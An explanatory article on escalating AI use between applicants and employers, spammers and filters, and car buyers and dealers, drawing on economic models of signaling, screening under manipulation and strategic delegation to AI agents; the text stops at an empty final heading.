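# Escalation between people's AI agents in hiring, messaging and negotiation

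## How AI on one side leads to AI on the other

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to write job applications, send messages and haggle over prices. Employers, email providers and sellers use it to sort the applications, filter the messages and haggle back. In an escalation, each side adopts more or stronger AI because the other side has done so. Journalists usually call this an arms race. It can leave everyone worse off, but sometimes it only moves money from one party to another, and sometimes the tools do enough good to justify their cost.

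### One job posting

In 2025 The Markup, an American technology news organisation, advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. Losowsky (2026) read them all and describes them in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*. Many applicants explained why they wanted the job in the same four sentences, which alternately summarised the organisation's "About" page and the job posting. A few left the words "ChatGPT says" in their answers. One claimed to have worked closely with journalists on data dashboards at a trucking company. Some applicants were probably impostors rather than job seekers using a writing tool. A man whom Losowsky interviewed by video turned out not to be the person whose career the résumé described.

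The Markup took its advertisement off three large job boards in less than a day and looked for candidates through its own outreach instead of screening applicants with AI. It was pleased with the person it hired, but honest engineers who relied on those boards could no longer find the job there, a harm that is hard to see afterwards.

Employers with many vacancies tend to turn to software. In *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform*, Royle (2026) interviews Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring platform Greenhouse. Chait describes tools that cost about $20 and apply automatically to every job on the platform. Recruiters cannot keep up, so they use AI to sort the applications, and candidates who hear nothing back apply to still more jobs. Chait calls this the "AI doom loop". His account calls for some caution because Greenhouse sells remedies for the problem. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says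 that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports much the same account from Dan Shapero of LinkedIn, which also sells a screening assistant. The 30% increase is relative to the years before the pandemic, and AI is not the only cause. Burleigh also notes that hiring in the United States is close to a ten-year low, and people send more applications when jobs are scarce, even without AI.

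In the last step of the loop, applicants start writing for the screener. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) points out that ChatGPT will put every keyword from a job description into a résumé on request. Using the same model as the employer may give applicants a subtler advantage. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common, had several large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) produce their own versions, and used the same models as judges. Most of the models favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés.

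Those were models of GPT-4o's generation, now well out of date, and two simple fixes cut the preference by between 17% and 63%, so we don't know how large the advantage is today. But whatever its size, applicants who suspect that a model will read their résumé have enough reason to let a model write it.

### The same loop in email and car sales

Spam has followed this course for decades, with senders rewriting their messages as filters block them. The security company Cloudflare, in *From reactive to proactive* (2026), calls email defence a "perpetual call-and-response arms race" and describes using language models to catch fraudulent messages, while spammers use them to polish their text and produce many versions of it. Hiring differs in that employers want some of the applications they receive, whereas almost nobody wants spam.

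In price bargaining over cars, dealers had AI for answering enquiries and setting prices before buyers had anything comparable. Then in July 2025 a company called CarEdge launched a program that contacts several dealers under a throwaway email address and negotiates for the buyer. CDG News (2026), a trade publication, reports that Chris Hudson, who manages a Subaru dealership in Salt Lake City, tried the program on his own sales staff without warning them, and they spent four hours negotiating with it. Hudson concluded that "we probably should build our own agent", and then built one.

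Much of the advantage of such a program is that it can keep negotiating. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people settle partly because their time is scarce, while software can run many negotiations at once and continue them for months. According to CarEdge's own figures, buyers who let the program go four rounds or more saved close to $3,000, against about $1,300 for those who stopped at two. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) reports these figures but warns that nobody has audited them, and the buyers who kept going may also have been those with the most to gain. In *AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping*, Schrager (2026) argues that shoppers in general have "little choice" but to use software of their own, because sellers use AI to push prices as high as they can. She adds that anyone who dislikes this can still go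 to a store, an alternative few job applicants have.

### Some terms

Shahidi and colleagues define AI agents as autonomous software that acts for human principals. A slightly wider definition is more useful here, covering any AI system that writes, filters, bargains or decides on someone's behalf. This includes a cover-letter generator as well as a program that applies for jobs overnight. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, such as Hudson's dealership or the buyer on the other side.

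An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, but it can still be a bad one. If every applicant uses AI, one who stops may lose out, even if all of them would prefer that nobody had started. Shahidi and colleagues argue that, for agents generally, the outcome can be poor even when each decision to adopt them is sensible.

Welfare is the total gain to everyone involved, minus everything they spend to get it. A transfer does not change welfare, because one party gains what another loses. CarEdge claims to have saved buyers roughly $40 million. If a buyer would have bought the same car anyway, the saving is a transfer from the dealer. But the program mostly removes extras such as paint protection and window tint. If the buyer never wanted the tint, and the dealer no longer pays someone to apply it, welfare also rises.

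Transfers also occur between people on the same side. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment by the economists Dubé and Misra on personalised prices, which a seller sets separately for each customer. They estimated that, compared with the best single price, such prices raised the seller's expected profit by 19% and cut consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, less what they did pay) by 23%. Yet more than 60% of customers got a lower price, so the losses fell on a minority of buyers. The two percentages have different bases, so we can't tell from them alone whether profit and consumer surplus combined rose or fell.

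### Three ways to lose

**A signal stops carrying information.** A costly signal is an action that reveals a quality because it is easier for people who have that quality. The economist Michael Spence formalized the idea in the 1970s. Cover letters used to work this way. The economist Judd Kessler writes in Knowledge at Wharton that good writers with strong backgrounds found it easier to produce an impressive letter, and that only people who really wanted the job would spend hours tailoring one. Now anyone can use AI to produce a tailored letter in minutes.

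*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the freelance-work site Freelancer.com, which gave some of its users an AI letter-writer. Users with the tool wrote better-tailored letters and got more interviews. But a tailored letter became a much weaker predictor of who would get an interview or the job, and employers relied more on work history and reputation. This shift limits the damage as long as those other signals remain reliable, but it also favours people who already have a work history.

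**Congestion uses up attention.** Congestion occurs when more requests arrive than the receiver can properly consider, so each added request harms the others. It would occur even if every request were honest and informative. Suppose a recruiter has ten hours for a vacancy. If applications rise from 100 to 400, the time for each falls from six minutes to 90 seconds. Whoever sends one more application, or deploys one more agent, pays for the tool but has no reason to consider the time this takes from everyone else's applications. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a theoretical paper about creative work, models the extra cost of searching a platform as β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the amount of AI in use and β and η determine the size of the effect. The cost rises with each addition, but by less each time.

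Employers can do this to applicants as well. Research described by MIT Sloan found that when AI made job posts easy to write, employers with no real interest in hiring posted more of them to see who was available. Posts became vaguer, and although there were more of them, employers filled no more positions, so applicants spent effort on vacancies that led nowhere.

**Rivals buy advantages that cancel out.** The loss here is what both sides spend. The blogger Azhdarchid writes in *Imagining the Car but not the Traffic Jam* that "For every agent, there is a counter-agent" and offers spam as the precedent. People spend a great deal on sending spam and on stopping it, and the two efforts largely undo each other. The title compares this to traffic, since a car gets one commuter to work faster but causes a jam when every commuter has one.

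### Two applicants and one job

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the third kind of loss arises even when each person behaves sensibly. Two equally good applicants compete for a job worth 10 to whoever gets it. Without AI, each has a 50% chance, so each can expect 5. An AI tool costs 1 and raises an applicant's chance to 80% if the other doesn't use it. The applicant with the tool can then expect 8 minus 1, or 7, and the other can expect 2. If both use it, their chances return to 50%, and each can expect 5 minus 1, or 4.

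| Who uses AI | Payoffs if AI only improves the odds | Payoffs if AI also creates 2 of real value per user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| One | 7 (user) and 2 | 9 (user) and 2 |
| Both | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 |

In the middle column, an applicant does better with AI whether the rival goes without it (7 against 5) or uses it (4 against 2). Both therefore adopt it and end up with 4 each when they could have had 5, a pattern known as a prisoner's dilemma. When only one applicant adopts AI, this transfers 3 of expected value from the other applicant to the adopter. The only welfare lost is what they pay for the tools, which is 1 if one adopts and 2 if both do.

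Suppose the tool also does something useful, perhaps saving an evening of form-filling, that is worth 2 to each user. Both still adopt it for the same reasons, but now each gets 6, which is more than before they adopted it. In general, with these odds, both applicants will adopt the tool whenever it costs less than its real value plus 3, and they will regret it only if it costs more than its real value.

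If AI costs 0.1 instead of 1, two rivals who cancel each other out waste only 0.1 each. The money spent on a $20 application tool is therefore a smaller worry than the tool's effects on signals and on recruiters' time, both of which the example leaves out. The gain in the right-hand column also depends on the spending stopping there. Suppose a new version comes out that costs another 1.5, adds no real value, and again gives a lone buyer an 80% chance. Both applicants buy it, and each drops from 6 to 4.5, below where they started. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), which models the academic job market for research assistants before their doctorates, similarly finds that a tool that raises productivity can still leave its users no better off, because they have to do more and more just to keep their relative standing.

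### What to measure

Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as still open. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a real market looks like the middle column or the right-hand one.

Match quality, meaning whether the job goes to someone who does it well or the car to someone who wants it, is the most important outcome and the hardest to observe. Cui and colleagues measure it by the share of posted jobs that led to an interview, to a hire and to completed work. Hiring managers' opinions are weaker evidence. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites a Greenhouse survey in which about 49% of hiring managers said that AI had improved the quality of candidates, but they could not compare the people they hired with those they would have hired otherwise.

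Walker reports that recruiters process roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, and that jobs take almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic. A full count of the time spent would also include applicants' hours, which aren't in employers' records.

Filters also turn away good candidates and wanted messages. Xu and colleagues stress that errors at the first stage of hiring are lopsided. A weak candidate who gets through wastes an interview, and someone may notice the mistake, but an employer that rejects a strong candidate loses that person and never learns of the error. Only 21% of the recruiters in Walker's figures were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified people. In addition, 38% of applicants said they had abandoned an application because it involved an interview with an AI. In car sales, dealers left 32% of the CarEdge program's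 messages unanswered, and at least some of those came from people ready to buy.

The remaining measure is who gains. If applicants with an AI tool get more interviews while the total number of interviews stays the same, other applicants get fewer, and following only the tool's users would make this transfer look like an overall benefit. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that employers' sensitivity to the wages workers asked for was about the same before and after the tool arrived. They infer that the split of gains between employers and workers hardly changed, and that the tool mainly changed which workers got the work. They call this preliminary because it covers only the period just after the launch, when employers could still rely on other signals.

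## Models of applicants and screeners

Spence set out his model of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Here is a small version with made-up numbers. Two applicants, one able and one weak, want the same interview, which each values at 4 hours of effort. The employer can't tell them apart. A good cover letter takes the able applicant 2 hours and the weak one 6, so only the able applicant writes it. The employer interviews whoever sent the letter and gets the right person. This works even if the job involves no writing, because it depends only on the difference in how much effort the letter takes each applicant.

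Now suppose AI cuts the time needed to write a good letter to five minutes for both applicants. Both send one, so the employer can't use the letters to tell them apart and can do no better than choosing at random. Economists call this outcome pooling and the earlier one separation.

Pooling does not always reduce total welfare. Before AI, the able applicant came out 2 hours ahead and the weak one got nothing. With the coin toss, each has half a chance at something worth 4 hours, so each can expect about 2. The able applicant is no worse off, because the time saved on the letter makes up for the lower chance of success, and the weak one is better off. The employer loses, because it interviews the wrong person half the time. Total welfare falls only if the harm from those mistakes exceeds the 2 hours the letter used to take. Able applicants do lose when they share the pool with many weaker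 ones. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates that employers on Freelancer.com would hire the ablest workers less often if applications stopped working as signals.

### Raising the bar

An employer can make applications informative again by asking for more work. Suppose AI cuts the time an able applicant needs for a cover letter from 2 hours to 1, and the time a weak applicant needs from 6 hours to 1.5. The letter alone no longer deters the weak applicant. If the employer asks for three times as much work, perhaps by adding a portfolio and a take-home exercise, the weak applicant faces 4.5 hours and gives up, while the able one faces 3 and still applies. The employer can again tell the two apart, as it could before AI, but the able applicant now spends 3 hours instead of 2.

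Vaccari proves a general version of this in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026). AI can lower welfare even when employers still find out exactly who is able, because the extra output can outweigh what the tool saves on each unit. By Vaccari's account, *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) adds a market for AI tokens (the units in which companies sell AI usage), lets workers build skills, and similarly finds that cheaper AI can raise the performance people need to stand out.

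In Vaccari's model, the companies that sell the tools also affect the outcome. When able applicants can still distinguish themselves from weak ones, only the able applicants buy AI. A seller can still profit from making its tool better for weak applicants, who never buy it, because able applicants must then buy more to avoid being imitated. If several sellers offer the same tool, competition pushes the subscription fee to zero and the usage price down to the cost of computing. Employers then learn everyone's ability, but applicants may use more effort and computing than under a monopoly.

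Pooling can also occur when AI is far from free. A subscription becomes worthwhile sooner for weak applicants because it saves them more work. Over some range, a weak applicant with AI can then improve a letter with less effort than an able applicant writing by hand. A slightly better letter therefore doesn't distinguish the able applicant, and a much better one may take more effort than recognition is worth, so both send the same letter.

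### Unequal skill at gaming

Applicants also differ in manipulation ability, or how easily they can make a submission look better without being better. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) examines how these differences make scores less informative. If an employer knows that everyone inflates a score by 10 points, it can subtract 10. But if some applicants add nothing and others add 20, a score of 80 may belong to someone who deserves 80 or someone who deserves 60.

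Frankel and Kartik (2022) consider a decision-maker who commits to a score with fixed weights. In their model, the best weight on data that people can manipulate shrinks towards zero as people's skill at doing so varies more. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) ask whether an employer could do better with a different kind of rule, such as a threshold, a menu of options or a lottery.

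In their model an employer fills a fixed share of its applicants' places. It sees each applicant's observable quality, z, which sums up credentials and work history. It doesn't see latent quality, x, which covers whatever else matters for the job, or manipulation ability, θ, which is of no use to it. Each applicant submits a report r about x, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. A report at or below the truth is free. A report above it costs

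c((r − x)/θ),

where c starts at zero and rises ever more steeply. The job is worth 1 to every applicant. The employer announces its hiring rule in advance, and applicants then choose their reports. Qian and Yu judge each rule by welfare, here the value of the matches minus what applicants spend on exaggeration.

For example, when c(u) = u², an applicant will send a report that secures the job as long as c(u) stays below 1, so the highest report worth sending is x + θ. The employer wants to know x but can only test the sum. The table compares a strong applicant (x = 0.9) with a weak one (x = 0.1) when every value of θ in the range is equally likely.

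| Range of manipulation ability | Report needed for the job | Strong applicant's chance | Weak applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 to 101 | 101 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 to 101 | 51 | 50.9% | 50.1% |

If a tool raises everyone's manipulation ability by the same amount and the employer raises the bar to match, the report stays as informative as before, but applicants spend more on it. A strong applicant in the middle of the range spends 54% of the job's worth on the report in the top row and 99% in the row below. When manipulation ability varies widely, as in the bottom row, reaching the bar is almost no evidence of latent quality.

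Suppose two applicants have the same record, but the weaker one is better at manipulation. Qian and Yu show that no hiring rule can make the stronger applicant's chance of the job exceed the weaker one's by more than c(gap in latent quality ÷ gap in manipulation ability), where c is the model's manipulation-cost function. If c squares its input, the limit for a quality gap of 0.8 and a manipulation gap of 10 is 0.08², or about 0.6 percentage points. With any larger difference, the weaker applicant would gain by copying the stronger one's report. As manipulation ability varies more among applicants, nearly every pair has a large gap in it, and the best rule converges to hiring on observable quality alone, which Qian and Yu call "strategic feature collapse".

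Their theorem shows that the value of reports falls toward zero, but not how fast. For some distributions of manipulation ability it falls extremely slowly, so an employer can't conclude from the theorem that letters are already useless.

### Giving every applicant the same tool

If dispersion is the problem, an employer could try to reduce it. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) models two groups of equally qualified applicants, one of which has a better language model for rewriting résumés. The employer can't tell which applicants used which model. With an ordinary cut-off score, the group with the better model passes at least as often as the other. Under the "two-ticket" scheme, the employer runs every résumé through its own model and keeps whichever version scores higher.

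Suppose a résumé falls just short of the cut-off, and each run through a good model has a 50% chance of lifting it over. An applicant with the model gets through half the time, and one without it never does. If the employer then runs both applicants' résumés through the model once, their chances rise to 75% and 50%, and the gap between them halves. Each further run by the employer halves the gap again.

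The guarantee for two tickets requires the employer's model to be no stronger than the applicants' best model, because a stronger one might lift unqualified people over the cut-off and force the employer to raise it. The proof that repeated runs eliminate the gap requires the employer's model to be at least as strong as the applicants' best model. An employer can meet both conditions by using that same model.

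Cohen and colleagues tested this on 520 résumés from designers and project managers, using GPT-4o. For the design job, when one group had GPT-4o and the other had no model, the second ticket cut the gap in acceptance between qualified members of the two groups from 27 percentage points to 1. The share of qualified applicants who got through rose from 22% to 38%. The gains were smaller for the project-management job, where the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the second group had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap started at no more than 4 points and the scheme changed little.

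In this test "qualified" meant only that the résumé came from the right occupation. Telling designers from project managers is easier than telling good designers from mediocre ones. The scheme stops differences in polish from distorting the ranking, but it can't restore what a carefully written letter used to show about its writer.

### Applicants without a track record

*Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, 2026) studies how hiring on observable quality alone shuts out people whose talent doesn't show in their record. As Qian and Yu describe the model, an employer pays for each evaluation and relies on experience and noisy application materials. When AI makes the materials less informative, the employer puts more weight on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have been good matches. A relatively cheap intermediate assessment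 can give these applicants another chance.

Suppose, for example, that a full evaluation costs 4 and finding a good hire is worth 20. If a letter shows that a beginner has a 30% chance of being good, evaluating that person brings in 6 on average, which is more than the evaluation costs. Without an informative letter, the chance is only 10% and the expected gain is 2, so the employer rejects the beginner unseen. Now suppose the employer can give a short test that costs 0.5. Every good applicant passes, and so do a fifth of the others. Of all beginners, 28% pass, and more than a third of those are good. If the employer tests everyone and evaluates only those who pass, it gains an average of 2 per applicant and spends 1.62, so beginners are worth considering again.

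Even this calculation leaves out part of the benefit. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave them public evaluations, some more detailed than others. Both the job and the extra detail substantially improved the workers' later employment. But the workers keep that benefit, and if they can't pay the employer that first hired them for it, employers hire too few beginners. AI that makes beginners harder to judge worsens this existing problem.

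An AI interview could serve as the cheap assessment. In *Better Together* (2025), reports from such interviews improved predictions most for candidates with short track records. An independent expert who scored 60 of the recordings agreed with 96.1% of the AI's skill classifications. However, the experiments covered junior technical jobs, where AI interviews probably help most.

Qian and Yu propose a remedy that needs no new assessment. The employer hires applicants with high observable quality without asking for a report. Applicants whose record would normally rule them out can still be hired if they send a very strong report. To make room for them, the employer slightly raises the cut-off for hiring without a report.

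The report track works because manipulation ability has a ceiling, which is 101 in the bottom row of the table. If the employer asks for a report of 101.75, only people with latent quality of at least 0.75 can reach it, and only if they are also among the best manipulators. An applicant with x = 0.9 has a 0.15% chance of reaching it. The very few people who get in this way are therefore all strong. The employer adjusts the requirement to each applicant's record, and for some cost functions the employer does better by adding a lower requirement that earns only a chance of the job. Qian and Yu prove that, when dispersion is large, this scheme captures essentially all the value that any rule could still extract from reports.

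Reports can add very little value. In one example, hiring on the record alone produces a match value of 1.375, and reports add roughly 0.01 divided by the measure of dispersion. Applicants hired through the report track also spend nearly everything the job is worth to them, so the track raises welfare only if they are much better than the people they displace.

The employer must also know the ceiling. If a new AI tool raises it from 101 to 102 without the employer noticing, an applicant with no latent quality can send a report of 101.75. Because AI tools change every few months, a cheap supervised test looks like the safer way to find talented beginners.

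Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Jabarian and Reshidi on applicants who can choose a human or an AI interviewer. Applicants pick whichever they expect to do better with, so an employer can learn something from the choice before the interview starts.

### Costly reports that change no hire

Applicants bear the cost of their reports, and an employer that cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason to consider that cost. Suppose it has already decided to hire the half of its applicants with the best records, but also requires from each of them a report that even the worst manipulator can produce. Everyone complies, so the requirement doesn't change who gets the jobs. If manipulation ability ranges from 100 to 101 and the required report is 100, a typical applicant spends about 98% of what the job is worth.

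Qian and Yu prove that this waste can approach the entire benefit applicants get from being hired. The employer would neither gain nor lose by dropping the reports.

In practice an employer has to read the reports, or pay for software to do it, which should strengthen the case for dropping them. But Qian and Yu hold the number of applicants fixed, and a tedious requirement may put off people who are barely interested. An employer with 400 applications could want to keep it for that reason alone.

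### Work that AI can't do for the applicant

Employers can change the task instead of asking for more of the same work. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) divides an applicant's work into creative effort, which is more productive for people with expertise, and mechanistic effort, such as writing boilerplate code, which is equally productive for everyone. In the model, AI makes only mechanistic effort more productive, and the employer sees overall performance but not how the applicant achieved it.

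If an hour of creative work earns an expert 8 points and a novice 3, while an hour of mechanistic work earns either of them 5, the expert does creative work, the novice does mechanistic work, and their scores differ. If AI raises the return on mechanistic work to 20, both switch to it and score 20. Any given score now takes them the same effort, so the difference in effort that Spence's model depends on disappears. Qiu and colleagues also find that competition leads less expert people to put more effort into mechanistic work than they would without rivals. They recommend evaluations that consist mostly of creative work, and larger rewards for the top performers.

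Their evidence comes from nearly 1,500 scripts that people submitted to machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. They used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each script. More able contestants used more creative techniques (about 50% more in one part of the paper, about twice as many in another) and roughly the same number of mechanistic ones. The competitions took place before ChatGPT, so the data fit the half of the theory in which AI is weak and scores still separate people, but can't be used to test whether screening collapses when AI is strong.

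The recommendation also assumes that AI can't do the creative part. Qiu and colleagues support this partly with 2023 studies of GPT-4 and other systems of that time. Current models do far more of that work, so a take-home task that separated experts from novices then may no longer do so.

Supervision is less vulnerable to progress in AI. Vaccari's model includes a "hard signal", such as a supervised work trial, which applicants must produce without assistance. If the trial is demanding enough, it distinguishes able applicants from weak ones by itself, and able applicants no longer need to buy AI to prove themselves. But a modest increase in supervised evidence can lead a monopoly seller of AI to switch from serving able applicants to serving weak ones, and the employer then learns less than before.

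A supervised test can also pass applicants with shallow understanding. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models recruiters who see an applicant's papers and the result of an imperfect test of understanding. Suppose 60 applicants have equally impressive papers. Twenty worked deeply and pass the test 90% of the time, while 40 relied on AI, have a shallow understanding and pass 25% of the time. On average, 18 deep workers and 10 who relied on AI will pass, so a recruiter who hires from this group will choose someone with shallow understanding more than a third of the time.

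### If manipulation ability goes with quality

Much of Qian and Yu's argument depends on the assumption that, among applicants with the same record, manipulation ability is unrelated to latent quality. This is plausible for some jobs. They give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at operating.

The evidence on AI writing is mixed. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) find in *Labor market signals* that AI improves weaker applicants' letters most. According to Qian and Yu, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make evaluation better or worse, depending on how it changes the signals of people with different levels of expertise.

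If weaker applicants are the better manipulators, reports can lose their value even without much dispersion. If the strong applicant from the table has a manipulation ability of 1.1 and the weak one 1.9, the highest report worth sending is 2 for both, and the employer can't tell them apart. Favouring modest reports wouldn't help the employer, since anyone can send one for free. Qian and Yu's advice to rely on the record still holds in this case, and even applies sooner. Their report track may not work, because it needs people who combine high latent quality with manipulation ability near the ceiling, and there may be none.

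If the best applicants are also the best manipulators, the main result fails. Suppose manipulation ability equals 1 + 100x. The strong applicant can then report as high as 91.9 and the weak one only 11.1, so differences in manipulation ability make the report more informative. An employer that ignored reports would lose useful evidence. Strong applicants are most likely to be the better manipulators in jobs that involve working with AI. Skill with the tools is also valuable to employers in those jobs, although the model assumes it isn't. A software company and a hospital could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from a polished application.

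The raised bar depends on Vaccari's similar assumption that AI saves weak applicants more work than able ones. If AI instead cut the time needed to write the letter from 2 hours to half an hour for the able applicant, and from 6 hours to 5 for the weak one, requiring the original letter would still keep the weak applicant out, and the able one would save an hour and a half.

Cohen and colleagues assume that access to better tools is unrelated to qualifications. If well-qualified people more often pay for the better model, polish is a clue to quality, and the employer's extra run removes that clue. Cohen and colleagues also assume that AI changes only the style of a résumé and adds no false facts. The Markup's applicant with the unlikely job at a trucking company suggests that this isn't always true, and the extra run gives no protection against invented experience.

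The argument about pointless reports requires none of these assumptions, only that applicants pay for the reports and that the employer ignores the cost.

Ranking applicants by their records works only if the records are true. In Qian and Yu's model, the employer observes credentials and work history directly, but real employers, including The Markup, also get impostors. An employer that ranks applicants by past jobs instead of cover letters has to check references and identities, or applicants will have as much reason to manipulate their records as they had to polish their letters.

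## Models of choosing an agent, and of agreements between agents

People who bargain through an agent have to decide how hard it should bargain. A car buyer, for example, can tell a program to meet the dealer halfway or to walk away above a certain price. Economists call this choice strategic delegation, and they worked out much of its logic for human agents long before anyone could delegate to AI.

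### Why a tough agent can pay

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Refusing to go higher won't work, because the seller knows the buyer would eventually give in. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

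An agent can replace the bet. The buyer tells the agent to pay $16,000 at most, makes it impossible to change that instruction in time, and lets the seller know. Schelling calls a limit the seller can't see a "needless surrender of flexibility". The tactic also fails if both sides use it at once. Suppose they bargain by letter, and each signs a binding demand before the other's letter arrives. If the buyer has committed to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

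A game with made-up numbers shows how this affects welfare. Two principals can share a gain of 10 if their agents reach a deal. Each principal chooses a soft agent or a tough one.

| Agents | Chance of a deal | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both soft | 100% | 5 and 5 |
| One tough, one soft | 100% | 8 (tough) and 2 |
| Both tough | 50% | 2.5 and 2.5 |

A tough agent earns more than a soft one whether the opposing agent is soft (8 rather than 5) or tough (2.5 rather than 2). Both principals therefore send tough agents, and half the deals fail. Switching one agent from soft to tough moves 3 from one side to the other, but switching the second as well reduces their combined payoff by 5. In the earlier example of two applicants and one job, the waste was the price of the tool. Here the waste is the lost deals, so it would remain even if the agents were free.

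If two tough agents reach a deal only one time in five, each principal's expected payoff is only 1. A principal who expects to face a tough agent then does better by choosing a soft one. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The game has two equilibria in which one principal chooses a tough agent and the other a soft one, and each principal prefers the one in which their own agent is tough. In a third equilibrium, both principals choose at random, picking a tough agent three times in four, and 45% of negotiations end without a deal.

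### When other people benefit

John Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied the idea to company managers. In Fershtman and Judd's model, two firms sell the same product and their managers decide how much to produce. The owners care only about profit, but each can pay a manager to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

A lower α makes the manager produce more. The rival's manager knows this and produces less, which is why the owner gains.

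Suppose the price is 130 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, the price is 70 and each firm earns 900. If only one owner chooses the best α, that owner's firm earns about 1,013 and the other about 506. In equilibrium both owners set α at 0.55, the price falls to 58 and each firm earns 648.

The owners together lose 504, but their customers gain 792 in consumer surplus, so welfare rises. The result may be similar if two dealers' agents compete aggressively for the same buyer. In the earlier game, no third party benefits from the lost deals.

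The result reverses when firms selling slightly different products compete by setting prices. Each owner wants a manager who is less eager for sales, because a rival who sees a high price will raise its own. Both firms then earn more, and customers pay higher prices. Sklivas (1987) independently reached both results. A pricing agent that is less eager for sales may therefore harm buyers more than one that competes hard for them.

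In both cases, the managers must know one another's incentives. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would learn these through repeated dealings. An AI agent's instructions are usually private. A dealer may learn them after a hundred negotiations with the same program, but a person selling one house won't. Owners also have less reason to distort their managers' incentives as the number of competing firms grows.

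### Choosing an AI agent as a game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, extend this reasoning to every choice that goes into an AI agent, including its model, its prompt and its tools. In their main example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Strong models create more value to share. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient but also shifts the split towards Player 2. These are three of the eight possible outcomes:

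| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The top row is the only equilibrium, because whatever the other side does, Player 1 does best with the cheap model and Player 2 does best with the cheap model plus the tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that both would be better off in the second row, though Player 1 would gain only 0.01. The top and bottom rows show the problem more clearly. When Player 2 adds the tool, Player 2 gains 0.05 and Player 1 loses 0.72.

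If a platform bans the tool, the players end up in the bottom row, which has the highest total of the eight outcomes. But Player 2 is slightly worse off, and so has a reason to oppose the ban. A payment of 0.1 from Player 1 to Player 2 would leave both better off than before the ban. Without a ban, a charge of 0.06 for using the tool would also make Player 2 drop it. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the payoffs to illustrate the problem, so they don't indicate how often it occurs.

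A mediator here is any outside body that changes the rules, payments or information. It can sometimes change the agents' choices by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two agents can communicate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. If they use the same one, the player who prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they use different ones, each loses 2. The mediator promises Player 1, who prefers ordinary language, a bonus of 6 for using it when Player 2 doesn't. Player 1 now always chooses ordinary language, so Player 2 does too, and the mediator pays nothing.

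This favours Player 1. The mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both players, which gives each an average of 4. Neither player gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it. A platform can also influence the agents' design by deciding what to reveal about its users' preferences.

In a narrower and more common sense, a mediator is a trusted third party that principals can authorize to choose for them on agreed terms. Suppose the principals in the first table can sign up with one. If both sign, the mediator sends two soft agents and each principal gets 5. If only one signs, it sends a tough agent for that principal. Signing is safe because a principal who signs alone gets the tough agent they would have chosen anyway. If the other side has signed, a principal who refuses gets at most 2.5, instead of the 5 they would get by signing.

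*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) points out that what such an intermediary can achieve depends on its power to keep principals from taking their choices back. It also warns that the infrastructure that improves matching and pricing can help firms coordinate tacitly. If two dealers let one mediator set their prices, the mediator could stop them from undercutting each other, and the dealers would gain at buyers' expense.

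Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the objection that markets may correct themselves and that a mediator may ban something useful. They accept that some markets don't need a mediator, and call for research into which do. A mediator is also more feasible in some settings than in others. A platform that already charges for each use of a model can adjust its prices, but many open-source systems have no central authority to collect a fee.

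### Agreements that don't require a prediction

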